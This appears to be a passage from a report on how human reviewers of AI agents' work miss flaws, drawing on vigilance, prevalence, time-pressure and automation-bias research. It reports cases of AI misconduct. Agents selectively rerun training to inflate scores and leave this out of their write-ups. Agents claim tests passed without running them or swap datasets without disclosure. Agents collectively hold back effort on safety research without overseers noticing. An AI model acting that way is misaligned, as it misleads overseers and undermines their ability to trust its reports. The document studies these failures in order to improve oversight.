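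Readers who raise their threshold for recall should normally detect fewer cancers. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues suggest that readers may start with a threshold so low that nearly all the recalls they first give up are of healthy women. The same pattern would appear if readers got better at telling cancers from healthy tissue as they settled into a batch. A decline in detection could also have been hidden by breaks, which the researchers did not control or record, or by the short batches, which take only 20 to 30 minutes. But performance in laboratory studies usually finishes declining within 25 to 35 minutes, so some decline should have shown. Detection was also about the same later in the day, at 0.85 percent in batches that both readers took second or later, compared with 0.83 and 0.88 percent in their first batches in the two arms of the trial.

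Several differences between the two jobs could explain the disagreement. The mammogram readers have all the evidence in front of them, and a second look takes seconds. They read at least 5,000 cases a year, and each month their centres review cancers found between screenings. A food inspector has to walk into the freezer, take temperatures, question staff and wait to see how they handle food, and can skip any of these steps without anyone noticing.

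Reviewing a research action is closer to the inspector's job. The write-up and the results table are on the screen, but opening the training file and comparing it with the test problems is extra work that a tired reviewer can skip. If the inspectors are a guide, a decline would show up first as shorter examinations. A developer can check for this easily, because a random sample in random order should contain about the same share of flaws in the morning as in the afternoon. If review times and flags both fall during the day, the reviewers have changed, not the items. As in the mammography trial, a fall in flags alone may be entirely a fall in false alarms.

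### One dangerous command among many safe ones

The sensitivity of 0.136 in the earlier calculations comes from an experiment in Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026). Claude Code, the company's coding agent, can ask its user to approve each command before running it. In "auto mode", an automated check reviews the commands instead and blocks those that look destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's own environment. Anthropic compared this check with people before making auto mode the default for several of its subscription plans.

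A research vendor hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study. They worked in a purpose-built environment and knew that someone was evaluating them, but not on what. Partway through each session, the text of one approval prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text changed, so nothing dangerous could run. The command was refused by 143 testers (13.6 percent). An automated check blocked 937 of the same commands (89 percent).

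The check blocked 800 commands that the testers approved, and the testers refused 6 that the check allowed. So both stopped 137 commands, and 110 got past both. The testers refused only 5 percent of the 116 commands that the check allowed, so human approval would have added very little protection beyond the check.

Testers also did worse as a session went on, refusing about 17 percent of the dangerous commands that came early but only about 5 percent of those that came after 50 or more prompts. The automated check's rate stayed flat. In an audit of 600 items with a flaw rate of 0.5 percent, reviewers who catch 17 percent of flaws have a 40 percent chance of finding at least one, while reviewers who catch 5 percent have a 14 percent chance.

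This looks like a vigilance decrement, but the experiment does not separate the effect of time from the effect of rarity. A tester who met the dangerous command after 50 prompts had worked longer and had also seen 50 prompts without a planted danger, and either could have made approval a habit. Each tester met only one dangerous command, so the comparison is between different people. Anthropic does not report how many of them met it late or whether its position was randomized. The early figure is more troubling because testers approved about 83 percent of the dangerous commands before they had much time to tire, so preventing the later decline completely would still leave most of the misses.

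The test environment could have biased the result in either direction. The testers had no code or data of their own at risk, which may have made them careless, but they also knew that someone was evaluating their work. Anthropic also had an interest in the outcome, since it built the automated check and published the result to support a product change that took effect a week later. Only a very large bias could produce a gap between 14 and 89 percent, though an independent repetition would be useful. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about the security of AI agents, agrees that asking people to click "OK" every few steps will not produce safe behaviour (Willison, 2026, in a post also titled *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*). His call for more independent confirmation concerns a different result in Anthropic's post, on attacks that hide malicious instructions in material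 the agent reads.

The 13.6 percent figure is hard to apply to an audit, mainly because approving a prompt is a different task from reviewing a sample. The prompt interrupts someone who is trying to finish a piece of software, and approving it is the fastest way back to work. An auditor has no other job to return to. People also respond differently to different requests. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users reject 39 percent of the plans the agent presents but only 3 percent of single permission requests. A deliberate audit should therefore catch more than 13.6 percent of flaws as plain as these. But anyone who read the prompt could see the dangerous command, while many research flaws are not visible in the item at all, so an auditor's sensitivity could be higher or lower than 13.6 percent.

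### When there is almost nothing to find

Wolfe and colleagues (2005) measured the effect of rarity in a visual search task, where people said whether a display contained a target. People missed 7 percent of targets when half of the displays contained one, 16 percent when a tenth did, and 30 percent when one in a hundred did. *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* lists several replications, and studies in which doctors missed more blood clots in the lungs and more wrist fractures when these were less common.

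In these figures, each tenfold drop in target prevalence adds about 13 or 14 percentage points to the miss rate. If the pattern continued, people would miss about 34 percent of targets at a prevalence of 0.5 percent, and 44 percent at 0.1 percent. This extrapolates from three data points.

Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, looked for the same effect among experts. Over nine months, they inserted 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without, one at a time, into the normal clinical work of 14 radiologists. This raised the share of cancers in the workload only from about 0.3 to 1 percent, and none of the radiologists reported recognising an inserted case. Six of the radiologists later read all 100 mammograms in a laboratory, where half of the cases were cancers. The radiologists missed 30 percent of the inserted cancers in the clinic, and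 the six missed 12 percent of the same cancers in the laboratory. In the laboratory, all six found 7 of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic, and at least one of them found each of the other 8.

The two settings differed in more than the number of cancers. In the laboratory, the radiologists knew they were in a study and no patient depended on them. Evans and colleagues argue that this should have made them less careful, yet their miss rate was lower there. The laboratory session also lasted about three hours, so any decline in vigilance would have raised the miss rate there and made the gap look smaller than it was.

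Evans and colleagues describe the effect of rarity mainly as a shift in threshold. False alarms did fall in their study, from 27 percent of healthy cases in the laboratory to 20 percent in the clinic, although that difference could be chance. But if only the threshold had shifted, the model above would predict a rate of about 10 percent in the clinic. With only 50 healthy cases, the data can't rule out a threshold shift alone, but a second cause is also possible.

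People may miss more when errors are rare because they stop searching sooner. In the account given in *Eye movement feedback fails to improve visual search performance*, someone who rarely finds anything learns to give up earlier, and so looks at less of each image before calling it clear. Eye-tracking studies of radiologists fit this account, since in more than a third of their misses they never looked directly at the area around the cancer. Another possible explanation is that people answer "nothing there" so often that they give that answer out of habit before they have finished deciding. This seems more likely when a reviewer approves work with one click than when they have to write a verdict.

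Recent experience also affects people's expectations. Ibanez and Toffel found that each additional violation at one establishment led inspectors to cite about 1.7 percent more violations at the next business they inspected. A reviewer who has just passed 60 sound research actions has seen no recent errors, and so may expect fewer. Some researchers have tried planting extra targets to make targets seem more common. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* reports one experiment in which this increased detections but almost tripled false alarms.

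The prevalence effect undermines a common way of measuring reviewers. Suppose a developer tests reviewers on a set in which half the items are flawed, and they perform as the radiologists did in the laboratory, with a sensitivity of 0.88 and a specificity of 0.73. Suppose also that in the real audit, where 1 percent of items are flawed, they perform as the radiologists did in the clinic, with a sensitivity of 0.70 and a specificity of 0.80. They will flag 20.5 percent of the audited items. If the developer applies the Rogan–Gladen correction using the error rates from the test, the estimated flaw rate is minus 11 percent.

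When reviewers miss a larger share of flaws as flaws become rarer, comparisons over time are also distorted. Suppose an agent improves, so that the share of its actions with a flaw drops from 10 to 1 percent, and the share of flaws that reviewers miss rises from 16 to 30 percent, as in the visual search experiment. The share of actions that reviewers correctly flag then falls from 8.4 to 0.7 percent. That is a twelvefold drop, while the true flaw rate fell tenfold, so the agent appears to have improved more than it did.

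### From images to code and logs

Most of this evidence comes from people looking at pictures or watching for brief signals, and the prevalence effect carries over to auditing research work better than the vigilance decrement does. In the classic vigilance experiments, a target vanished within moments, so a lapse of a few seconds was enough to miss it. Reviewers can keep a log file open for as long as they need, so the laboratory decrement is a weak guide to reading code. They could still decline as the inspectors did, by doing less as the day goes on. The prevalence effect does not depend on brief signals. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* notes that people who screen images can look at each one for as long as they choose and still miss more when targets are rare.

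Some evidence also comes from text. Sawyer and Hancock (2018) gave people a simulated office job with 300 emails to handle. *Human Cognition Through the Lens of Social Engineering Cyberattacks* reports that 20, 5 or 1 percent of the emails were malicious, depending on the group. Attacks were significantly more likely to succeed at 1 percent, and accuracy fell along a logarithmic curve as attacks became rarer, much as in the visual search figures. However, each person in the 1 percent group met only three attacks. Anthropic's testers, who were reading commands, also did badly when almost every prompt was harmless.

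A reviewer can spot a malicious email or a dangerous command by reading it, much as a radiologist can spot a tumour on a scan. The contaminated test in the invented audit shows up only in an hour-long comparison of files, which is easy to skip. Stopping early saves the reviewer nearly the whole hour, compared with a few seconds on a mammogram. A reviewer who has checked dozens of claims this way and found them all sound has a strong reason to stop at the results table, so the rarity of errors may well do more harm in research review than it does with images. The effect sizes in these experiments, such as a rise from 12 to 30 percent, should not be used as estimates for code and logs.

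## What happens when there is more to review than time allows?

Even a rested reviewer who expects to find flaws may stop at the results table because 50 more items are waiting. Suppose one reviewer has 20 hours a week for 200 sampled research actions, or six minutes each. If the agents triple their output and the developer keeps sampling the same share, the reviewer has 600 items and two minutes for each. If it takes five minutes to work out what an experiment was for, the reviewer used to have one minute left to look for flaws and now has none, even though the weekly count of reviewed items has tripled.

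Time pressure pushes verdicts towards approval because a reviewer can pass an item with one click, but to flag it they have to find something wrong, write it down and perhaps defend it to the colleague whose agent did the work. If managers count items cleared, every flag also lowers the count. Missed flaws do not lower it and usually go undiscovered, so reviewers who begin to approve everything get faster and see no bad result. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, lists human oversight that "saturates" among the failures that organisations running many agents should expect.

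A sampled audit can avoid some of this pressure. When a pool is large, its size hardly affects the strength of a clean result, so a developer whose agents triple their output can keep examining 200 items. A rule such as "review 0.5 percent of everything" loses this advantage because the number of items to review grows with output. Code review can't keep that number fixed either, since people are supposed to approve every change.

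### Patent examiners who get less time

The best evidence that time pressure changes verdicts comes from the US Patent and Trademark Office. Examiners there decide whether an invention is new and not obvious, mainly by comparing it with earlier patents and publications. The law presumes that an application deserves a patent, so examiners must grant it unless they can state a reason to reject it. They spend an average of 19 hours on each application. Granting a patent requires almost no written justification and takes less time than even a weak rejection.

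The patent office sets the hours an examiner gets for each application by technology and pay grade, and each promotion cuts them by 10 to 15 percent. For applications about artificial intelligence, an examiner gets 45.1 hours at grade GS-7 and 23.4 hours at GS-14. Frakes and Wasserman (2017), in *Is the Time Allocated to Review Patent Applications Inducing Examiners to Grant Invalid Patents?*, used these cuts as a natural experiment. They collected 1.4 million applications filed since March 2001 and decided by July 2012, and matched them to staff rosters covering about 9,000 examiners. Supervisors assign applications within a technology group largely at random, so a newly promoted examiner should get much the same mix as before. They compared each examiner's decisions with that examiner's own decisions at earlier grades, which rules out the explanation that lenient examiners get promoted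 more often.

Examiners' grant rates rose with every promotion. They were 18.6 percentage points higher at GS-14 than at GS-7, or 10.3 points higher after adjusting for years of experience. The office granted 68 percent of applications overall. Within each of the higher grades, the rate eventually fell between promotions, whereas it should have risen if examiners just became laxer with age. Examiners who had been at GS-14 for nine years or more had a grant rate over 5 points lower than when they first reached that grade.

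The promoted examiners also did less of the slowest work. To reject an invention as obvious, an examiner usually has to piece together several earlier documents, while one document is enough to show that it isn't new. The share of rejections based on obviousness was 5 percentage points lower at GS-14 than at GS-7. The share of prior art found by the examiner rather than the applicant also fell by 5 points, or by 2 points after allowing for experience. In an audit of AI research, the equivalent of an obviousness search is comparing the training file with the test problems.

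The extra patents that GS-14 examiners grant seem to be weaker, so their higher grant rate probably does not correct for junior examiners being too strict. Frakes and Wasserman tested this with 172,103 US patents whose owners had also applied in Europe and Japan, where patent offices apply similar standards but spend more on each application. Both foreign offices approved the same 44 percent of these inventions. That share was 7 points lower for patents from GS-14 examiners than for patents from GS-7 examiners. By a rough calculation, at most a quarter of a GS-14 examiner's grants are ones a GS-7 examiner would have refused, so those must have done far worse abroad than the rest to lower the average by 7 points. Metro, Moshiri and Avery, three patent lawyers, report a related pattern: patents from examiners who allow fewer applications have lower invalidity rates.

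Promotion can also weaken supervision, which could explain part of the increase in grant rates. Examiners gain the right to sign off some of their own decisions late in GS-13 and all of them at GS-14. Grant rates also rose at earlier promotions, which don't bring this right, although supervisors may informally relax their checks there too. Frakes and Wasserman argue that examiners who were shirking would have no particular reason to cut back on obviousness rejections.

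A rival explanation for the extra approvals is that examiners learn with experience. In a chapter of *Empirical Essays in Innovation Economics*, written with two colleagues, Wilson-deGrazia (2019) studies approvals in the first round of examination, which also become more common with seniority. Experienced examiners often agree a correction with the applicant instead of rejecting the application and waiting for a new version. The chapter finds that this practice mostly explains the rise in first-round approvals, without a loss of quality, though it does find a difference in quality between junior examiners and those at GS-14. Wilson-deGrazia did much of the work while employed at the patent office, and the three published a version as deGrazia, Pairolero and Teodorescu (2021), *Examination incentives, learning, and patent office outcomes*. Learning may well account for some of the extra approvals,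 but it doesn't explain why the patents did worse abroad.

Frakes and Wasserman estimate that giving every patent examiner as many hours per application as junior (GS-7) examiners get would lower the patent office's grant rate by about 14 percentage points, or 40,000 to 45,000 patents a year. Having less time may well make research auditors pass more items too, since they also have to pass an item if they can't name a flaw. The size of the effect will probably differ, because auditors have minutes or hours rather than days.

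### Auditors who sign for work they have not done

Financial auditors often know when they are taking shortcuts, according to surveys, whereas the patent records don't show whether examiners knew. Auditors sign for each prescribed step of an audit when they complete it. Signing for a step without doing it or otherwise covering it is called premature sign-off. Alderman and Deitrick published a survey on the subject in 1982, and auditors in several countries have since admitted to this and similar shortcuts.

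In *The impact of time budget and time deadline pressures on audit behaviour*, Nehme, Michael and Haslam (2022) surveyed staff at the four largest accounting firms in the UK and concluded that auditors take such shortcuts knowingly. They also review earlier studies of which work auditors cut. Margheim and Pany (1986) found that auditors were more likely to sign off prematurely on steps they thought unimportant. Coram and colleagues (2004) found that pressure on the time budget led auditors to accept doubtful evidence, and that auditors tended to cut samples short when they thought the risk of a misstatement was low. Otley and Pierce (1996) found that senior auditors would meet their time budgets far less often if they stopped cutting quality and hiding hours.

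More recent surveys also link tight time budgets to premature sign-off, including one in New Zealand by Gundry and Liyanarachchi (2007), *Time budget pressure, auditors' personality type, and the incidence of reduced audit quality practices*, and a Saudi dissertation by Alyousef (2024). The relationship may not be linear. Soobaroyen and Chengabroyan (2006), also covered in the review by Nehme and colleagues, found that premature sign-off rises as budgets tighten but falls when they are extremely tight, perhaps because auditors stop trying to meet an impossible budget.

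These self-reports can't be turned into a miss rate. People tend to under-report their own misconduct, and Nehme and colleagues reached their respondents through the firms' training seminars, which may have made the respondents more guarded. The same person usually reports both the pressure and the shortcuts, so someone who resents the workload may exaggerate the pressure to excuse the shortcuts. It is also impossible to tell from an admission how many steps the auditor skipped, or whether any of them would have uncovered an error.

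Regulators who inspect finished audits provide a check that doesn't depend on auditors reporting their own lapses. IFIAR, the international forum of audit regulators, tracks the share of inspected audits of listed public-interest companies in which inspectors found at least one problem. That share generally declined from 2014 but has risen since 2022. The inspectors count many kinds of problem, so the rise can't be attributed to skipped steps or time pressure.

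### More code and fewer comments in open-source AI projects

AI companies do not publish their code reviews, so Bodkin and colleagues studied public AI projects on the code-sharing site GitHub, covering 2,135 repositories from 224 organisations. Developers on GitHub propose each change separately, colleagues can comment on particular lines, and someone then merges the change into the shared code. The researchers compared the first quarter of 2024, before the coding agents they could detect were in use, with October 2025 to June 2026.

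The median amount of code submitted by 337 regular contributors rose from about 6,300 to 17,700 lines a quarter. By the end, 17 percent of proposed changes showed visible signs of AI, such as a coding agent's name in the change record. The table compares merged changes in the two periods and leaves out accounts that merge changes in bulk. The last two rows are calculated from Bodkin and colleagues' published monthly totals.

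| | Early 2024 | June 2026, no AI detected | June 2026, AI detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changes that a human reviewed | 77% | 79% | 71% |
| Human comments per 1,000 lines | 4.0 | 1.8 | 1.4 |
| Lines per reviewed change | 366 | 603 | 772 |
| Comments per reviewed change | 1.4 | 1.1 | 1.1 |

Comments per line fell by more than half, mostly because changes got larger. For changes with no detected AI, the average size grew by about two thirds, while the number of comments on each one fell by about a quarter. This is consistent with reviewers giving each change slightly less attention and having to spread it over many more lines. However, the line counts include machine-generated files and code copied from other projects, which may need no comments.

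People reviewed much less of the work from bulk accounts, 42 of which merged at least 300 changes in a single quarter. Humans reviewed about half of these accounts' changes in early 2024 and 20 percent in June 2026. Part of that drop reflects a different mix of projects, because in repositories that were active throughout, humans reviewed 44 percent in June 2026. Bodkin and colleagues define these accounts by volume alone, so the drop is evidence about volume, not necessarily about AI.

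Fewer comments could also have harmless causes. The code may have improved, automated reviewers may now raise the minor points first, or the discussion may have moved elsewhere. The 332 repositories active throughout show nearly the same fall, so a change in the mix of projects does not explain it. The comparison between the two 2026 columns is weak, because many AI tools leave no trace and some of the "no AI" changes must contain AI-written code. The study also has no data between March 2024 and October 2025, when roughly half of the decline happened, and it doesn't count flaws that reviewers missed. Bodkin and colleagues call the fall suggestive of reduced attention, which seems right.

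### Why a high approval rate proves little

Permission prompts are an extreme case of high volume. According to Anthropic, users of Claude Code may have to decide on dozens or hundreds of commands a day, and they approve 97 percent of requests. Sixty-two percent of users have at some point bypassed the prompts or told the agent to stop asking about shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions start with the prompts bypassed.

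Users reject 39 percent of the agent's plans, so a general reluctance to say no can't explain why they refuse so few commands. Users see a plan at a natural pause, and it covers a large piece of work rather than a single step. Anthropic suspects that many users approve permission prompts by reflex.

The contrast doesn't prove it, because plans and commands may deserve rejection at very different rates. A user can reject a sound plan just because they want the work done another way, but there is rarely a reason to refuse a command that lists the files in a folder. Anthropic acknowledges that most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands. If 3 percent of the commands were dangerous, users with perfect judgement would also approve 97 percent.

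This objection applies to any audit, since a good agent and a careless reviewer both produce a high approval rate. If reviewers raise no false alarms, the share of items they flag is *s*·*p*, the sensitivity times the flaw rate. Flagging 3 percent is then consistent with a flaw rate of 3 percent and a perfect reviewer, 6 percent and a reviewer who catches half, or 22 percent and a reviewer with the 13.6 percent sensitivity of Anthropic's testers. If false alarms are possible, the reviewer may have flagged only sound items and passed every flawed one. Even a long log of accepted and rejected items is therefore not enough to work out either the sensitivity or the flaw rate. Anthropic had chosen the dangerous command itself, and could not otherwise have measured how often its testers failed.

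In *Examiner Characteristics and the Patent Grant Rate*, Lemley and Sampat (2008) describe the same difficulty at the patent office. Of nearly 10,000 applications filed in January 2001, 70.5 percent had led to patents by June 2008. Lemley and Sampat had concluded from these data that the office was not a "rubber stamp", because it blocked a fair number of applications. But they did not know how many applications deserved a patent, so they could not tell whether the grant rate was too high, too low or about right.

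A log is more informative if it also records who made each decision and how busy they were. When items are assigned at random, their quality should not depend on the length of the queue, so if the approval rate rises in busy weeks, the workload is affecting the verdicts. Frakes and Wasserman's study uses the same approach, with promotions instead of busy weeks. Randomly varying how many items each reviewer receives would give a developer cleaner evidence of whether pressure matters. Identifying the wrong approvals would still require a separate check, just as Frakes and Wasserman needed the foreign decisions to judge the extra patents.

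### Records that can tell the difference

Consider two invented reviewers who each examine 200 items and flag six.

| | Reviewer A | Reviewer B |
|---|---|---|
| Items approved | 97% | 97% |
| Median time on an approved item | 14 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Approved items for which the reviewer opened the trace | 90% | 8% |
| Planted errors caught, of 20 | 16 | 3 |

The time a reviewer spends on an item is useful mainly for showing when it was too short for a proper check. If finding a contaminated test takes an hour of comparing files, a reviewer who passed the claim after two minutes did not check for one. Two minutes may be plenty for a crashed run, so the developer should compare the time with what that kind of item requires. The software should record the time, because people under pressure misreport their hours. Auditors who finish a job in their own time without recording those hours make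 an impossible time budget look realistic, and the next team may then get the same budget. Automatic timing can overstate the time spent, since a reviewer may leave an item open during lunch.

A record of opened files is more specific. For the contaminated claim, it would show whether the reviewer ever opened the training data. Such a record is useful only if the files exist and the reviewer can access them. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) examined 24 published systems, most of them for AI or other computational research. Of these, 83 percent had released their code, but only 38 percent had released the random seeds or execution traces needed to reproduce a run. A developer auditing its own agents can keep better records, but it has to decide to do so before the agents start work.

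Neither record can establish that a reviewer understood what was on the screen. Planted errors give better evidence because the right answer is known. With only 20 of them, the 95 percent interval for sensitivity runs from 56 to 94 percent for reviewer A and from 3 to 38 percent for reviewer B. These intervals are wide, but they are enough to tell the two reviewers apart. Each reviewer flagged six real items. If all those flags are correct and the planted errors are typical of real ones, the estimated number of flawed items is seven or eight in A's sample and 40 in B's.

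Reviewers who learn that managers count opened files can open them without reading them. Catching planted errors is harder to fake, as long as reviewers cannot recognise which errors were planted. The developer also needs to plant some in the busiest weeks, since a reviewer who catches 16 of 20 planted errors with 15 minutes per item may catch far fewer with two minutes.

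## Do reviewers check the work or the agent's account of it?

Even a reviewer with plenty of time may not find the flaw, because they read the agent's own explanation first. In the hypothetical audit, the reviewer could spend an hour on the write-up and its results table, never open the training file, and still feel that they had examined the experiment.

Automation bias, or relying too heavily on a machine, leads to two kinds of error. In an omission error, a person misses a problem because the machine did not report it, as when a reviewer never thinks of overlapping data because the write-up doesn't mention it. In a commission error, a person accepts something the machine got wrong even though better evidence was within reach, as when a reviewer accepts the statement "all tests pass" when the agent ran no tests.

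### Cockpits, mammograms and heart sounds

Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick demonstrated both errors in *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999). Students flew a simulated flight and had to respond to gauge readings. Some had a computer aid that announced events and recommended what to do. These students knew that the aid was very reliable but not perfect, and that the gauges were always right. When the aid failed to announce an event, students with the aid responded 59 percent of the time, compared with 97 percent for those without it. When the gauges contradicted the aid's recommendation, students followed the aid in about two thirds of cases.

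Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey reviewed the research in *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (2010) and explained such results through attention. People have limited attention and shift it away from whatever a dependable machine seems to be handling, especially when they have other tasks to do. Relying on the machine usually does no visible harm, which encourages them to do it again. Some people who make commission errors never look at the evidence that contradicts the machine, while others look at it without taking it in. Parasuraman and Manzey found the bias in experts as well as novices, and concluded that training and instructions do not reliably prevent it.

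Doctors make the same errors with AI. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a 2023 experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The suggestions were right for the first ten mammograms and wrong for 12 of the other 40. Very experienced radiologists rated 82 percent of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 46 percent when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the figures were 80 and 20 percent.

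In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) tested whether doctors would notice an AI system breaking down. Their 48 participants, 18 of them final-year medical students, classified 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal. They had learned that the AI had been 96 percent accurate in earlier tests. In the experiment, it was right on nine of the first ten recordings, six of the next ten, five of the next ten and none of the last ten. For the last ten, the researchers also showed a picture of a different recording from the one playing, as an extra clue that something was wrong.

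Participants classified 81 percent of the first ten recordings correctly and 58 percent of the last ten. Half of them, chosen at random, gave their own answer before seeing the AI's and could then revise it. Their first answers did not get measurably worse over the session, so harder recordings or tiredness can't explain the decline in their final answers. Answering first did not prevent that decline. On the last ten recordings, this group's final answers were 52 percent correct, compared with 65 percent for participants who saw the AI's answer first.

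In the last block, the AI was always wrong and there were only two possible answers, so every wrong answer from a participant matched the AI's. Participants got 42 percent of answers in that block wrong, though they would have got some of those wrong without help. Afterwards, only 6 of the 48 participants mentioned without prompting that the AI had become less reliable. When the researchers asked directly about changes in the system, 18 did.

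These participants heard every recording and could replay it as often as they liked, yet those who answered first sometimes abandoned a correct answer. Schlicker and colleagues found that participants lost confidence in their own diagnosis sooner than they lost trust in the AI. They tentatively suggest that the advertised 96 percent led doctors to doubt themselves instead of the machine. A reviewer who opens the training file and half suspects an overlap could likewise drop the suspicion after rereading a confident write-up, and a log of opened files would not show that this had happened.

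A research agent is right most of the time, so an AI that is wrong ten times in a row is a poor model of one. The first block, in which the AI was right on 90 percent of recordings, is closer to an audit. Participants were right on 81 percent, so they also rejected some correct advice.

### A guide written by the party under audit

An agent does the research and also writes the reviewer's guide to it, whereas the cockpit aid had no part in causing the events it failed to announce, and the AI in the heart-sound study did not make the recordings. A reviewer who relies on the agent's guide is like a financial auditor who lets the company's managers explain which invoices are worth opening.

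This makes omission errors more likely where there is a flaw. If an agent never considered that training and test data might overlap, it has no reason to mention the possibility in the write-up, so the description the reviewer gets has the same gap as the experiment. An agent that did something it should not have can also leave that out, and the rest of the write-up may still be entirely accurate.

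Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026), in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, measured how much coding agents leave out of their reports. In 5,851 real sessions with developers, they compared the agent's final message with a log of its actions, which the software around the agent records. A typical session contained 59 actions, and a typical message made four claims. On average, the claims referred to about one action in eleven. A language model given only the message scored 0.20 at identifying which kinds of action the agent had taken, where 1 is a perfect match.

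Any summary has to leave out some actions, but the amount left out barely predicted whether the developer would later change or remove the agent's code. The agent's messages omitted only 1.6 percentage points more of the actions in sessions where that happened than in other sessions. Reviewers therefore can't use thin summaries to decide which items to check more closely.

The agents in these sessions abandoned 28 percent of the steps they had planned. When an agent kept to its plan, its final message tended to match its actions. The further it departed from the plan, the more the message resembled the plan rather than its actions, with a rank correlation of 0.55. So an agent that planned to check for overlapping data and never did might write a summary implying that it had. The measure is crude, since it compares the order of six broad types of action and most messages contain only a handful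 of claims. It does not establish that the messages were false.

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich also checked 99 claims by hand and found support in the log for 36. They had picked the claims to cover a range of verdicts from an automated checker, so this is not an estimate of how often agents' claims lack support. One agent wrote that all tests passed when it had only searched the text of the test files. Another reported that it had pushed its changes to the shared repository, but its log contained no push command. Claims like these can still be true, since someone may have run the tests before the session began, but the reviewer has no evidence for them except the agent's word.

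### Accurate sentences and missing facts

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found the same problem in research write-ups when it asked two agents, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, to invent a training method (Owen and Bye, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). Each agent had 3,000 hours of GPU time. The researchers compared the results with those of a recent human-developed method that neither model had seen. Sol's method achieved 15 percent of the human method's gain after an adjustment for its slower training, and Fable's did not improve performance.

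Their write-ups gave a better impression. Both agents had repeated nearly identical training runs, so a useless method could get a good score by chance. If such runs typically vary by one percentage point, the best of ten will be about 1.5 points above the average even if the method hasn't improved. The transcripts showed that both models recognised that this would inflate their scores. Fable described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", where a checkpoint is a version of the model saved during training. Fable's write-up mentioned the reruns only in passing and for some of the measurements, and Sol's did not mention them.

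Both write-ups also overstated how new the methods were. They described in detail mechanisms that had little effect, and barely acknowledged the existing work the agents had drawn on. A newer model, GPT-6 Astra, scored higher by partly rebuilding the human method, which it had probably seen in training. The model didn't mention that method in its account, though it had searched the starting code for the method's name.

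Owen and Bye note that the first two write-ups were not directly untrue, so a reviewer who checks each sentence against the results will find it supported. To discover the inflated score, the reviewer needs a list of all the training runs, including those the agent did not report. Owen and Bye conclude that a person would have to check all of the AI's research carefully, which removes much of the benefit of using it.

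In another case, agents openly recorded what they were doing, but nobody read the record for three days. *Anthropic's AI Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the site yage.ai, recounts the incident from Anthropic's August 2026 risk report. As part of legitimate safety research, several Claude agents were looking for training data that would seem harmless to monitors but make a model misbehave. The agents shared a notebook and submitted their datasets to an automated scoring system. The researchers rarely dealt with the agents directly and followed progress through the scores, datasets and summaries.

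One agent became concerned that the task amounted to optimising data to get past safety monitoring. It decided to stop searching for new techniques and only polish existing ones, and it recorded this in the notebook. Other agents read the entry and did the same. The scores still looked normal. After three days, someone who thought progress was slower than expected opened the notebook and found the explanation.

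The agents had not hidden anything, so a reviewer who sampled and read one of the notebook entries would have found the problem, while one who sampled a submitted dataset and looked at its score would have passed it. According to *Anthropic's AI Risk Report*, the incident did not breach any safety defence, but Anthropic was worried that agents could hold back effort on safety research without people noticing. Holding back effort would be much harder to detect if the agents had not written down their reasons.

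### The paper alone, or the paper with its logs

How much a reviewer can find depends heavily on which records they have. In *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025) studied four flaws in papers by two systems that automate machine-learning research. The flaws were choosing unsuitable benchmarks, letting test data leak into training, misusing metrics, and trying several methods on the test data but reporting only the best result. For each flaw, they assembled 200 projects, half of which had the flaw. They then asked a language model to identify the flawed projects, either from the paper alone or from the paper with its logs and code.

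| Flaw | Accuracy, paper alone | Accuracy, with logs and code | Sensitivity, paper alone | Sensitivity, with logs and code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsuitable benchmarks | 57.5% | 72.5% | 67% | 87% |
| Data leakage | 45.5% | 80.0% | 47% | 83% |
| Misused metrics | 49.0% | 73.5% | 42% | 76% |
| Reporting only the best test result | 53.5% | 70.0% | 32% | 67% |
| All four | 51.4% | 74.0% | 47% | 78% |

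Half of the projects were flawed, so guessing would give 50 percent accuracy, and the model did barely better when it saw only the paper. The logs and code helped most with data leakage, the flaw in the invented audit. In the Rogan–Gladen correction, the denominator (sensitivity plus specificity minus one) would be 0.03 for the paper alone and 0.48 with the full record. Dividing by 0.03 multiplies every sampling error by more than 30, so an audit based on papers alone could not estimate the flaw rate.

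Even with the full record, the model was not a good auditor, because it still flagged 30 percent of the sound projects. In an audit of 200 items, ten of them flawed, it would raise about 65 flags, and 57 of those would be false alarms.

The size of the improvement also depends on how Luo and colleagues built the test. Examples of data leakage and misused metrics were scarce, so they inserted these flaws by hand. For leakage, they describe changing the code so that the training set included the test set, and altering the logs to match. If they left the paper unchanged, it contained no sign of the flaw, and no reader, including a human expert, could have done better than chance from the paper alone. The auditor was also a 2025 model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, with instructions on what to look for, so its scores don't predict how people or newer models would do.

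The two systems sometimes replaced the dataset they had been given with a smaller or invented one on their own, and did not always disclose this in the paper. In several runs, one system reported 100 percent accuracy on a test in which the researchers had secretly reversed 20 or 30 percent of the answers, so a genuine score could hardly exceed 80 or 70 percent. The researchers could tell from the paper that something was wrong only because they had reversed the answers themselves.

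### What people did with a trace

Human reviewers may still miss an error when they are given the agent's trace. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar et al., 2026) reports three studies that used Magentic-UI, a Microsoft system in which an agent operates a web browser. Its trace combines the agent's plan, a text description of each action, summaries of groups of actions, and screenshots. All the participants worked at a large technology company.

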